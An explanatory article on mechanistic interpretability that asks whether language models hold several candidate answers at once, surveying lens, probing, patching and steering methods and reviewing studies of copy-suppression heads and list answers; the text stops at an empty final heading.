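# Do neural networks carry several candidate answers in parallel until output?

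## What it means to hold several answers at once

A large language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and calculates, over many steps, a probability for every word that might come next. Researchers call the numbers it computes along the way activations. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out what these numbers represent and how they produce the output. It can investigate whether the activations contain a single answer that becomes clearer step by step, or several answers that exist side by side until a late step makes one of them the strongest.

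Whether a network holds several answers at once depends largely on what counts as "holding" one. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a paper on getting more accurate answers out of models by comparing their layers, uses the prompt "The capital of Washington State is" as an illustration. The right continuation is Olympia, but Seattle is the city most people associate with the state. Seattle has a high probability at every layer, while Olympia starts low and climbs in the higher ones. Both are candidate answers, meaning specific responses that someone can read from the activity before the output, whichever of them the model finally gives.

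### From a prompt to a word

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Rarer words take more than one token. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four for "Colosseum". For simplicity, we assume that the prompt has six tokens, one per word, and that Olympia and Seattle are one token each.

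Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2), and this vector passes through a stack of layers, 48 in that model. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. A layer reads it, calculates something, and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write a layer as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

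$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream between the layer's two steps.

The attention step uses several attention heads in parallel. Each head compares the current position with itself and earlier positions, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1, and brings over a weighted mixture of information from those positions. At the final token, "is", one head might bring over information from "Washington" and another from "capital". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It maps the vector to a longer one, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and maps the result back to the original length. MLP blocks often do the factual lookup, so the step from "capital" and "Washington State" to "Olympia" plausibly happens there, though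 the division of labour between attention and MLP blocks isn't strict.

Layers add to the stream, so if a block in layer 12 writes something that favours Seattle, that contribution stays in the sum until the end unless a later component writes the opposite.

After the last layer the model multiplies the stream at "is" by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score, or logit, $z_i$ for every token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

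$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only differences between logits matter here, because adding 1 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The program then samples a token, drawing it at random according to the probabilities, or takes the most probable one. It appends that token to the text and runs the model again. If the token is Olympia, the text doesn't show that Seattle was a candidate, but later positions can still use the activity at "is" through attention.

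### Spread-out probabilities are not enough

The answer is trivially yes if every output with nonzero probability counts as a candidate. The exponential in the softmax is never zero, so the model always gives some probability to Seattle, to Spokane and to unrelated words such as "aardvark". By this count, GPT-2 always holds 50,257 candidates, one for each token in its vocabulary.

Training on varied text encourages a model to spread probability over several answers. The usual penalty for each training token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that sentences opening like the prompt continue with Olympia 60% of the time and with Seattle 40%, because some people get it wrong. If $p$ is now the probability of Olympia, the average penalty is $-0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = 0.6$. A model that put all its probability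 on Olympia would receive an infinite penalty the first time Seattle appeared. Chuang and colleagues suspect that this objective is one reason models make things up, because it leads them to give some probability to sentences that conflict with the facts in their training data.

Different internal states can also produce the same output of 60% and 40%, so we can't tell from the output alone whether a network holds two answers. The rows of $W_U$ for Olympia and Seattle probably point in somewhat similar directions, because both are cities in the same state. A network could therefore contain a single direction, meaning roughly "a city in Washington State", that raises both scores. Or it could contain a separate contribution for each city, which an experimenter could change one at a time. Only in the second case does the network hold two answers in any interesting sense.

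### Four tests

Whether a network holds several answers at once can be split into four questions. Are several specific answers readable at the same layer and position, for the same input? Does the network use each of them? Do they compete? At what layer or token, called the settling point, does the leading candidate stop changing?

An answer is readable if an outside tool can recover it from the activity better than it recovers suitable controls. Finding Seattle is weak evidence if the tool finds Spokane just as easily. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of models that give way to a majority, counts how often the name of interest appears among the 100 highest-scoring tokens, which is less than 0.1% of the vocabulary, and subtracts the same count for a control name. The answers must also be readable at the same layer and position, because Seattle at layer 10 and Olympia at layer 30 could mean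 that the model switched from one answer to the other without ever holding both.

Philosophers draw a similar distinction between information that is readable and information that is in use. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science for when activity represents something: the activity carries information about the thing, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activity can in principle misrepresent the thing. Losing candidates are hard to fit to the second criterion, at least as Harding words it, because a candidate like Seattle doesn't help a model name the capital. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third criterion and objects to tying representation to a task, because each attribution would then hold for only one task and explain less. For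 candidate answers, a simpler, causal criterion of use seems best. The network uses an answer if changing the activity that represents it changes the output as predicted, whether or not the output improves.

Competition between candidate answers has to show in the logits, the scores before the softmax. Softmax probabilities sum to 1, so when Olympia's probability rises, the total for the other answers must fall, even if nothing in the network connects them. In the logits, competition means that more activity for Olympia leads some component to lower Seattle's score. Lowering a score that earlier components raised is called suppression, and some components do something like it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe attention heads that consistently push against the correct answer, so that disrupting them improves performance. Suppression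 alone doesn't establish competition, because a head might lower Seattle's score in every sentence, whether or not there is a rival answer.

*Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the settling point. Its k-th saturation layer is the layer after which the token in k-th place stays the same to the end. When 60,000 tokens of news text were run through GPT2-XL, the top token tended to settle first, then the runner-up, then the third. In one example, "toy" takes first place for good at layer 44, "ball" second place at 45 and "ribbon" third place at 46. The same order, down to the fourth token, appeared in an untrained copy of GPT2-XL with random weights, so at least some of the pattern must come from the architecture. The order of settling is therefore weak evidence that candidates compete, with the winner decided first and the others ranked afterwards.

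The settling point also moves with the kind of word. In the 32-layer LLaMA-7B, Chuang and colleagues asked for the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize and the year. The predictions for small words such as "was" and for words copied from the question hardly changed after the middle layers, while those for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last few. One would expect Olympia to behave like the name and the date. (Studies of multiple-choice tests look for the same point in the ranking of the options.)

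### Reading an answer before the output

The simplest reading tool is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in the post *interpreting GPT*. It applies the model's final readout to an intermediate layer, as if all the remaining layers added nothing:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$$

The function "norm" is the rescaling the model applies before its readout. Applied at "is", the lens ranks the full vocabulary at every layer, including Olympia and Seattle. In GPT-2 the results often make sense. Partway through a passage about GPT-3, after "an aut", the top guess at some middle layers is "oreceptor", and at later layers it is the correct "oregressive". The final top token is often among the highest-ranked by the middle of the network, even where another token is still ahead. The logit lens can therefore be used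 to test for readability and settling. It can also show a token's score falling from one layer to the next, which is a first hint of suppression.

The lens relies on the assumption that a concept at an intermediate layer already lies along the direction it will have at the output, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out. A network doesn't have to work that way. For example, layer 20 could store "Olympia" along a direction $c$ at right angles to Olympia's row in $W_U$, and a block in layer 40 could detect $c$ and write the output direction. At layer 20 the lens would give Olympia a score of zero from this source, although the information is there. Something like this happens in real models. In the original post's test on a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 completed the repetition correctly, but "plasma" ranked low in the lens until the very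 last layers. The model must have carried the word in some other form.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured the logit lens's error by comparing the average probability it gives each token with the average in the final output. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, two other open models, the lens's top token was often just the input token in more than half the layers, so for the Washington prompt it might show nothing but "is". A candidate's absence from a logit-lens plot is therefore poor evidence that it is absent from the network.

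The tuned lens is their remedy. For each layer it learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ that translate the layer's format into that of the last one:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts the translation until the reading matches the model's final output as closely as possible. This removes most of the bias and lets the tool read layers where the logit lens gives nonsense. However, this training target can hide losing candidates. If Olympia will win and layer 20 makes that predictable, training pushes the tuned lens to show Olympia at layer 20, even if the activity there is still mostly about Seattle. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps. Skipping ahead makes the model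 appear to settle on an answer earlier than it does, while a lens that cannot read other formats may well make it appear to settle later.

The tuned lens is more elaborate than the logit lens, but it isn't always more informative. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict from lens readings whether a model's answer to a trivia question was right. On the three LLaMA models where they tried both lenses, the classifiers were about 78% accurate with logit-lens readings and within half a point of that with tuned-lens readings. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right between 59% and 70% of the time.

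The Jacobian lens is a newer variant of the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues nudge the activity at a layer, calculate how the final layer responds, and average this over a thousand texts. They then multiply $h_\ell$ by the resulting matrix $J_\ell$ before applying the logit-lens formula. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ leaves $h_\ell$ unchanged. They applied the Jacobian lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 just before it named something it had been told to think of, such as a sport. Across fourteen categories with ten candidates each, the lens ranked the candidates in largely the same order as the output did.

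A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to read a chosen piece of information from the activity. It needs no assumption about the output format, so it can find an answer that the lenses miss. When looking for two answers at once, it is better to train a separate yes-or-no probe for each, because a single probe that must choose between Olympia and Seattle will divide 100% between them and cannot show that both are present. A powerful probe can also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activity. Barez and colleagues describe a common safeguard, which is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real one.

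### Changing the activity to see what follows

Lenses and probes can detect information in a network's activity, but they do not show whether the network uses it, since activity can lie along a direction that affects neither later components nor the final readout. An early layer might represent Seattle merely because "Washington" and "Seattle" often occur together in text. Testing whether the network uses the information requires changing that activity and measuring the effect.

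Activation patching replaces activity in one run with activity from another. For the Washington prompt the steps might go like this:

1. Run the model on "The largest city of Washington State is", where Seattle is the right answer, and save its activity.
2. Run it on "The capital of Washington State is", but overwrite the activity at "is" in one chosen layer with the saved version.
3. See how far the output moves from Olympia towards Seattle.
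4. Repeat for the other layers.

Patching between these two prompts traces only the difference between them, here "capital" versus "largest city". It misses components that deal only with the state, because both prompts name the same one. Finding those components would require patching from a prompt about a different state, such as Oregon.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions of patching give different evidence. Patching in activity from a run with the right answer tests whether a part is sufficient to restore that answer, while patching in activity from a run with the wrong answer tests whether the part is necessary for the right one. A part can be sufficient without being necessary when the network has a backup. Some attention heads become active only when the usual one fails, and in one study the replacement made up for about 70% of the lost effect. An experimenter who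 deletes Seattle from one place and sees little change therefore cannot conclude that the network wasn't using it.

Patching the whole vector carries over everything in it, so a shift to Seattle shows that the imported activity was enough to change the answer, but not that the faint Seattle in the original run had any effect. A more precise experiment changes only the part of the vector along Seattle's direction. Gurnee and colleagues made this kind of change with their lens. When the model was about to output "Soccer", they replaced the soccer component with an equally large rugby component, and the model output "Rugby". In a larger set of such swaps, the new item reached the top five outputs in 88% of trials. The result shows that the network uses whatever is represented in that format. It is weaker evidence about a runner-up that was already present, because they deliberately picked new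 items from outside the model's ten likeliest outputs.

Steering is an even simpler method, in which researchers add a multiple of a chosen vector to the activity, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, to push the output one way or, with a negative $\alpha$, the other. It works for the test of use and can also work for the test of competition, where researchers strengthen the Seattle signal at a middle layer and check whether a later component lowers Olympia's logit. But a model could respond to a strong added Seattle signal even if the ordinary run contains none, so steering needs to be paired with a reading of the ordinary run.

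### Two answers in one vector

A small calculation shows how the tests fit together. Let A be Olympia and B be Seattle, and ignore every other token and the rescaling. Suppose their readout directions $a$ and $b$ have length 1 and are orthogonal, that is, at right angles, so that $a \cdot b = 0$. At some layer the stream at "is" is

$$h = 3.0\,a + 2.6\,b$$

Multiplying $h$ by $a$ gives 3.0, and multiplying by $b$ gives 2.6. An experimenter can read or change either part of $h$ without affecting the other. Since $e^{3.0} \approx 20.1$ and $e^{2.6} \approx 13.5$, the softmax assigns 60% probability to A and 40% to B.

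A later component now writes $-2.0\,b$ into the stream. B's score drops to 0.6 while A's stays at 3.0, so A's probability rises to 92%. If the component had written $+2.0\,a$ instead, the scores would be 5.0 for A and 2.6 for B, and A's probability would again be 92%. A plot of probabilities therefore can't show whether the component suppressed B or supported A.

Many studies therefore report the logit difference, the score of one answer minus that of another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend it partly because it can detect components that work against an answer. Probability can distort the size of an effect, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the logit difference goes from 0.4 to 2.4 in both versions of the example, so finding out which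 score moved requires looking at the two scores separately.

Deleting B before the component acts is a weak test of whether the network uses B, because the output barely changes. If the component then has nothing to subtract, A ends at 95% instead of 92%. A losing candidate will often appear unused in this kind of experiment because the network has already removed most of it. Adding 3.0 to B is a better test. B's score rises to 5.6, the component subtracts 2.0, and B wins with 65%.

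A and B compete only if the component lowers B because A is present. Deleting A and running the rest again tests this. If the component lowers B regardless, B ends at 0.6 against 0 and gets 65%. If it lowers B only when A is present, B keeps its full 2.6 and gets 93%. A leads both before and after the component, so the settling point lies before it, even though the drop in B is the most visible event in the example.

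### The averaging problem

Experimenters usually average results over hundreds of inputs, which can make a model appear to hold two answers at once when it holds only one for each input. Suppose a model reads 100 differently worded prompts. For 60 of them, its activity contains only A, which scores 5.0, while B scores 0. For the other 40, it contains only B, which scores 6.5, while A scores 0. The mean scores are $0.6 \times 5.0 = 3.0$ for A and $0.4 \times 6.5 = 2.6$ for B.

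These scores match the example above, though no input holds both answers. Averaging probabilities doesn't distinguish the two arrangements either, because A gets about 99% in 60 of the cases and almost nothing in the rest, which again averages to about 60%. Sampling one output per prompt would also give about 60 Olympias and 40 Seattles under either arrangement. The same thing can happen across layers, if A is present in one half of a range and B in the other. The statistic in *Silent Dissent* is a mean over a band of layers and then over all records, so it cannot show on its own that two names were present together.

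The remedy is to examine each input before averaging. One way is to count the inputs in which both answers beat their controls at the same layer and position, which gives 100 if every input is like the worked example and 0 in the mixture. Another is to multiply the two scores for each input and average the products, which gives 7.8 in the first case and 0 in the second. Ranks and right-or-wrong scores work less well because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, they round off each input's result before averaging and can hide any contribution too small to cross a threshold. A runner-up that never reaches first place is one such contribution. Neuroscientists can also lose information about individual trials when they average an animal's recordings over many of them.

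## A remembered fact against a false statement in the prompt

The easiest way to study two candidate answers is to plant one of them. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models a false sentence such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. A model that learned the capital in training can recall Warsaw, or it can copy London from the prompt. The experimenters know both candidates in advance, so they know which two words to look for in the activity. (A model told to lie is a harder case, because it has to find the false answer itself.)

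Yu and colleagues paired each of 248 countries with every other country's capital, producing 62,992 prompts. Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 24 layers, gave the remembered capital 43% of the time and the one stated in the prompt 26%. Most of the other answers repeated the country's name. The remembered answer was more common in larger models and for countries that appear often in the training text, as one would expect if a better-learned fact makes a stronger candidate.

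*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) covers more kinds of facts. Each prompt states a falsehood and then repeats it without the last word, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The next word can be Apple, the remembered fact, or Google, copied from the prompt. The 10,000 prompts come from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs facts with plausible false alternatives. The fact beat the copied answer in only 4% of prompts in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and in 30% in Pythia-6.9B. Google is arguably the correct continuation after "Redefine", but that matters less here than whether the network still carries Apple as a candidate when Google beats it.

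### Where the two answers enter

Ortu and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and token position. In GPT-2 small's early layers, the copied answer scores highest at the position of the word "Google", and the fact scores highest at the subject, "iPhone". The first MLP block roughly doubles the fact's average logit there, from 0.9 to 1.93 in the second sentence, as if the model attached the maker's name to the product as soon as it processed the word. In later layers both answers score highest at the last token, "by", and only attention heads can have moved information about them there.

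At the word "by", the average logits for the remembered and copied answers both rise from below 1 to about 15. The copied answer's logit becomes the higher of the two after the fifth layer, and the gap keeps growing until the output.

To find out which components produce this lead, Ortu and colleagues used logit attribution. Because the residual stream is a sum, a word's score splits into one contribution per component if we hold the final rescaling fixed. A head that writes the vector $a$ at the last position contributes

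$$\Delta = w_{\text{copied}} \cdot a - w_{\text{fact}} \cdot a$$

to the copied answer's lead, where the two $w$ vectors are the rows of $W_U$ for the two words. A positive $\Delta$ favours Google and a negative one favours Apple.

Layers 0 to 4 contribute almost nothing. In later layers, attention blocks matter more than MLP blocks, and a few heads produce most of the effect. L9H6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from 0. L9H6 and L9H9 account for 65% of layer 9's contribution towards the copied answer, and L7H2 and L7H10 account for 75% of layer 7's. L10H7 and L11H10 account for about 70% of all the network's negative contributions, which count against the copied answer.

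### How the fact wins

A head with a negative $\Delta$ might raise Apple's logit or lower Google's. L10H7 and L11H10 lower the copied answer's logit by 1.13 and 1.05 on average, more than any other head does, and they don't raise the fact's logit unusually much. Like the copying heads, both attend mainly to the word "Google", but they lower its logit instead of raising it. So when Apple wins, it is mainly because these heads have lowered Google's logit.

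When Ortu and colleagues removed the two heads, the share of factual answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. This relative drop is large, but it amounts to only about 350 prompts in 10,000 because GPT-2 small rarely gives the fact even with the heads intact. Strengthening the heads had a much bigger effect. When the researchers multiplied each head's attention weight from the last token to the false answer by 5, GPT-2 small gave the fact about half the time. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share of factual answers from 30% to about 50%.

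Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, reran the GPT-2 small experiment with more multipliers. They also reworded the prompts, for example by changing the first sentence to the form "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google."

| Multiplier | Factual answers per 10,000, same sentence twice | Factual answers per 10,000, first sentence reworded |
|---|---|---|
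| 0 | 65 | 506 |
| 1 (no change) | 412 | 2,186 |
| 2 | 1,377 | 4,895 |
| 5 | 5,032 | 7,651 |
| 10 | 5,274 | 5,427 |
| 100 | 70 | 9 |

A multiplier of 0 gives 65 factual answers, the same 0.65% that Ortu and colleagues found, so the two heads probably affect the answer almost entirely through their attention to the false word. A multiplier of 100 disturbs the model so much that it mostly gives neither answer. As a control, Campregher and colleagues changed randomly chosen heads in the same layers. With multipliers up to 10, the model mostly kept giving the copied answer, so the choice of heads matters.

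In layer 15 of Pythia-1.4b, Yu and colleagues found a "memory head" whose contribution favours the remembered capital. Multiplying its output by −0.7 raised prompt-copied answers from 26% to 86% and cut remembered ones from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the head had less effect, raising remembered answers to only 50%. They think the head promotes remembered place names, because the main directions it can write decode to words like "Italian", "Naples" and "Athens".

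This head may not work by promotion, though. Yu and colleagues shortlisted heads by the logit difference, then chose the one whose scaling changed the most answers in the intended direction. A head that lowers the copied city's score could pass both steps, and its main directions could also read out as place names. A negative multiplier also reverses what the head writes rather than just silencing it. The intervention changed the phrasing of the answers too. Before it, 7,961 answers began with "The capital of" and the country's name. Afterwards, 57,440 did, and 92% of those gave the copied city. The head may therefore affect how the model starts its sentence, and that phrasing may then lead to the copied city.

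### What held and what failed

In a second re-examination, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) added a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and tried other wordings and subject areas. They reproduced most of the original findings in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B: late layers decide the outcome, attention matters more than the MLP blocks, and a few heads favor the fact by lowering the copied answer's score.

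They also found a fault in the data. Ortu and colleagues meant to include only prompts that the model completes correctly without the false sentence. That was true of 9,137 of the 10,000 prompts for Pythia-6.9B, but of only 5,179 for GPT-2 small. In the rest, there may have been no strong remembered answer. The main result held in a properly filtered set of 6,098 prompts, where strengthening the two heads still raised GPT-2 small's factual share from 5% to 46%.

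A more serious problem is that the subject often contains the answer. More than half of the GPT-2 small prompts concern vehicles or electronics, with product names like "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007". Campregher and colleagues counted such leaks in 62% of the prompts. A model can complete these without recalling anything, because the true answer and the false one are both in the prompt for it to copy. The leaks probably also explain why the fact seemed to enter at the subject. For prompts about arts and entertainment, Dotsinski and colleagues found that neither answer scored high at the subject. In Pythia-6.9B the fact was easier to read at the words for the relation, such as "was developed by", than at the subject.

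The leaks also inflate the effect of strengthening the heads. With a multiplier of 10, GPT-2 small gave the fact in 71% of the prompts that leak it and in 23% of the others. The fact overtook the copied answer only in prompts about vehicles, computers and internet companies. The gap between prompts with and without leaks was smaller in Pythia-6.9B, where strengthening the heads raised factual answers in the prompts without leaks from about 30% to about 40%.

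The prompt's wording affects the answer about as much as the heads do. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 small gave the fact in 49.8% of prompts without any intervention. Much of the copied answer's usual lead must therefore come from the repetition. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found even larger effects of wording in newer models. Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital in the question format that Yu and colleagues used, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of".

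Changing individual heads fails most clearly in Llama 3.1 8B. One head strongly promotes the copied answer, while support for the fact is spread over many heads. Switching off the copying head, or strengthening the two heads that most promote the fact, raised factual answers only from 15% to about 22%. Either this model spreads the computation over more heads, or the logit lens fails to identify the heads that determine the answer.

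### Do these heads carry the fact?

L10H7 and L11H10 might have nothing to do with facts. They might suppress copying of any kind, without containing any information about who developed the iPhone. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, had already reached this view of L10H7 by studying it on ordinary web text. They describe three steps, using the prompt "All's fair in love and":

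1. Earlier components predict a word that is already in the text, here "love".
2. L10H7 picks up this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which helps the right word, "war".

None of these steps requires a fact. The head's weights also fit the description. For 85% of the vocabulary, attending to a word puts it among the ten words that the head lowers most. To test how much of the head's behaviour the three steps explain, McDougall and colleagues removed everything except its attention to words the model was already predicting and its lowering of those words. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the output. L11H10 behaves similarly and often takes over when L10H7 is missing. This kind of suppression could also help a model avoid repeating an answer.

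Campregher and colleagues tested the two readings by making the first sentence true, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple." Strengthening the heads should do little harm if they target false statements, but should make "Apple" less likely if they suppress copying. In GPT-2 small, the share of factual answers fell steadily as the multiplier rose, to below 90% at 5 and below 70% at 10. In Pythia-6.9B, it also fell below 70% at 10, and most of the other answers were "the" or "also". This is strong evidence that the heads don't distinguish true statements from false ones.

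The results for prompts without leaks support the same conclusion. At a multiplier of 10, GPT-2 small gave the fact in 23% of them and neither answer in 45%. When the copied answer is lowered, the model outputs the next candidate, which is often not the fact. Some of these cases will be prompts where GPT-2 small had never learned the fact.

So the heads probably carry no facts, but "copying of any kind" is too strong for the larger model, Pythia-6.9B, where L20H18 works mainly on places and languages and L21H7 on organisations. The heads' roles may also depend on how the prompt presents the false claim. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) ranked the heads in Gemma-2b that most affect whether the model follows a one-sentence false claim. Two of the top four had the opposite effect when a longer, persuasive passage made the claim.

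### Applying the four tests

Both answers are readable at the last position in the same layers, but the plots average over thousands of prompts, so some prompts might carry only the fact and others only the copied answer. The plots also track only these two answers, and part of the rise to 15 might be common to every company name. The strengthening experiment is better evidence about single prompts. Among the 3,771 prompts without leaks, GPT-2 small gave the fact about 870 times at a multiplier of 10. Without intervention, it gave the fact only 412 times in the full 10,000. So in more than 400 prompts, the model gave the fact only once the copied answer was weaker. The two heads are in the last two layers, which leaves the model little chance to look up the fact afterwards, so the fact was probably already there.

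The network clearly uses the answer it copies from the prompt. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, removed the five attention heads that most favoured the prompt's answer from models in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The versions without instruction tuning then followed the prompt 31 to 83 percentage points less often, while removing random late heads changed almost nothing. Removing the five heads that most favoured the remembered answer had a much smaller effect, 4 to 25 points, so the evidence that the network uses that answer is weaker.

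The evidence for competition is even weaker. Competition would require the suppressing heads to lower Google because Apple is present, but L10H7 responds to the prediction of Google itself, and these heads lower a true answer even when the prompt contains no false one. The two candidates may interact only when their final scores are compared. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) provides the best hint of an earlier interaction. Disrupting Gemma2-2B's attention to the false word increased its attention to the subject, and the remembered answer overtook the copied one. But a head's attention weights sum to 1, so reducing attention to one word increases it elsewhere, whether or not the network compares the answers. A more direct test would be to delete Apple from the stream and check whether L10H7 still lowers Google.

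Fouilhé and colleagues found that, on average, the choice between the remembered fact and the false statement is settled in the second half of the network. This held in every model family they tested, with means taken over 500 prompts per condition. Farahani and colleagues argue that the last token is too late to intervene, because steering there reduced copying without bringing the fact back. GPT-2 small seems to be an exception, since the attention weights that Ortu and colleagues changed belong to the last token.

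The answer to a single prompt can also be settled later than the average suggests. Setting those weights to 0 cut factual answers from 412 to 65, so in at least 347 prompts the model gave the fact only because of two heads in the last two layers. The fact probably overtook the copied answer in those layers, although the average curve has the copied answer ahead from the middle of the network onwards. Averages can also hide a head's effect. In Pythia-6.9B, L24H5 favours the copied answer for places and the fact for languages, but its average contribution to the copied answer's lead is only 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78.

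## Questions with several right answers

A request for three cities in China has many right answers, and the model shouldn't give any of them twice. If the model already raises Shanghai's score while it is answering "Beijing", it has a good candidate for the next line. But it could instead look up each city only when it reaches that city's line.

Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, found that two language models raise all the answers at every step and then lower the ones they have already given. The models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which have 32 layers each. Yan and Jia asked for lists of cities, songs and films, and kept only the lists with three correct answers:

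| List | Number of subjects | Llama: all three correct | Mistral: all three correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities in a country | 168 | 122 | 118 |
| Songs by an artist | 2,077 | 276 | 221 |
| Films with an actor | 8,790 | 1,235 | 799 |

These counts are averages over three wordings of the request. The low numbers for songs and films are partly due to strict marking, which rejected "Mission: Impossible" if the answer key had only "Mission: Impossible - Fallout".

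### One list, three answers

For China, both models wrote Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. Yan and Jia stopped the text just before each answer and used the model's final readout to convert the output of every attention and MLP block at the last token into scores. This is the logit attribution from the previous section, applied to whole blocks instead of single heads. Their curves are averages over many lists, so the Chinese cities below illustrate the average pattern rather than measurements for China alone.

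1. Before the first answer, attention blocks in the middle layers bring information about the country to the last token, where the score of the word "China" rises. From the middle layers onwards, the MLP blocks raise Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou together, and by much more than attention does. Beijing comes out highest.
2. Before the second answer, attention brings in the country again and the MLP blocks again raise all three cities, including Beijing. From about layer 28, attention lowers Beijing, and the MLP blocks lower it too. Shanghai wins.
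3. Before the third answer, the MLP blocks raise all three cities once more. Late attention now lowers both Beijing and Shanghai, which leaves Guangzhou.

In the last few layers both kinds of block raise the answers again, especially the unused ones. Raising Beijing a second time and then lowering it presumably lets the model use the same lookup for every line of the list. The pattern also held for the fourth and fifth answers in longer lists of films. Neither model produced enough correct lists of ten to test.

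These results don't require the cities to compete with each other. The late layers seem to lower Beijing's score because it is already in the text, and they might lower it just as strongly if Shanghai were a weak candidate. The curves also make it hard to tell at which layer the answer is settled, because they show each block's contribution and not the running total. If Beijing still leads at layer 27 before the second answer, Shanghai overtakes it only in the last five layers.

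### Tracing the effect to particular words

To find out which words in the prompt cause the raising and lowering, Yan and Jia devised a method called Token Lens. An attention head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so one can keep only the terms that come from chosen tokens, such as those of "Beijing". For a set of tokens $T$ in layer $\ell$, this part of the attention output is

$$a_\ell(T) = W_O^{\ell}\,\mathrm{concat}_i\left(\sum_{t \in T} p_t^{\ell,i}\, v_t^{\ell,i}\right)$$

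Here $p_t^{\ell,i}$ is the weight that head $i$ gives to token $t$, $v_t^{\ell,i}$ is the vector it takes from that token, and $W_O^{\ell}$ is a matrix that turns the heads' joined outputs into a vector the layer can add to the stream. Applying the final readout to $a_\ell(T)$ shows how attention to "Beijing" changes each city's score.

In the final layers, attention to an earlier answer lowers that answer's score, much as copy-suppressing heads do in GPT-2 small. Attention to "China" raises the score of the word "China" in the middle layers and lowers it from about layer 28 onward, which makes sense because the country's name doesn't answer the question.

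MLP blocks work on one position at a time, so Token Lens can't be applied to them. Yan and Jia ran each prompt twice, once normally and once with every attention weight from the last token to a chosen word set to 0, and compared the MLP blocks' outputs. When the last token could attend to "China", the MLP blocks promoted all three cities more than when it couldn't. When it could attend to "Beijing", they suppressed Beijing but promoted the cities the model had not yet named.

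So an earlier answer also helps the model find the next one. Yan and Jia think the model may be reusing work from the previous step, where it had already raised all the answers. That would mean losing candidates survive from one line of the list to the next. However, the model raised Shanghai at the token just before "Beijing", while the experiment cut attention to "Beijing" itself. A simpler explanation is that the word "Beijing" is a clue to other Chinese cities, as it would be in any text.

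Yan and Jia also tested whether the models use the country's name and the earlier answers. They added noise to one or the other, restored the original activity in one part of the network, and measured the change in the probability of the next answer. Restoring the most important parts raised it by around 0.55 or more in both cases. The effect is large, but it isn't specific to suppression, because noise on "Beijing" could disrupt the whole list. A more direct test would cut late attention to "Beijing" and count how often the model then writes it twice.

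The evidence on how recall and suppression are divided among the heads is weaker. Yan and Jia counted how often each head raised or lowered the country or one of the answers by more than one standard deviation from its layer's average. Heads that often raised one of these words also tended to lower one, so Yan and Jia suggest that recall and suppression may not be independent. But a head that simply writes large vectors would score high on both counts.

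### A right answer that loses late

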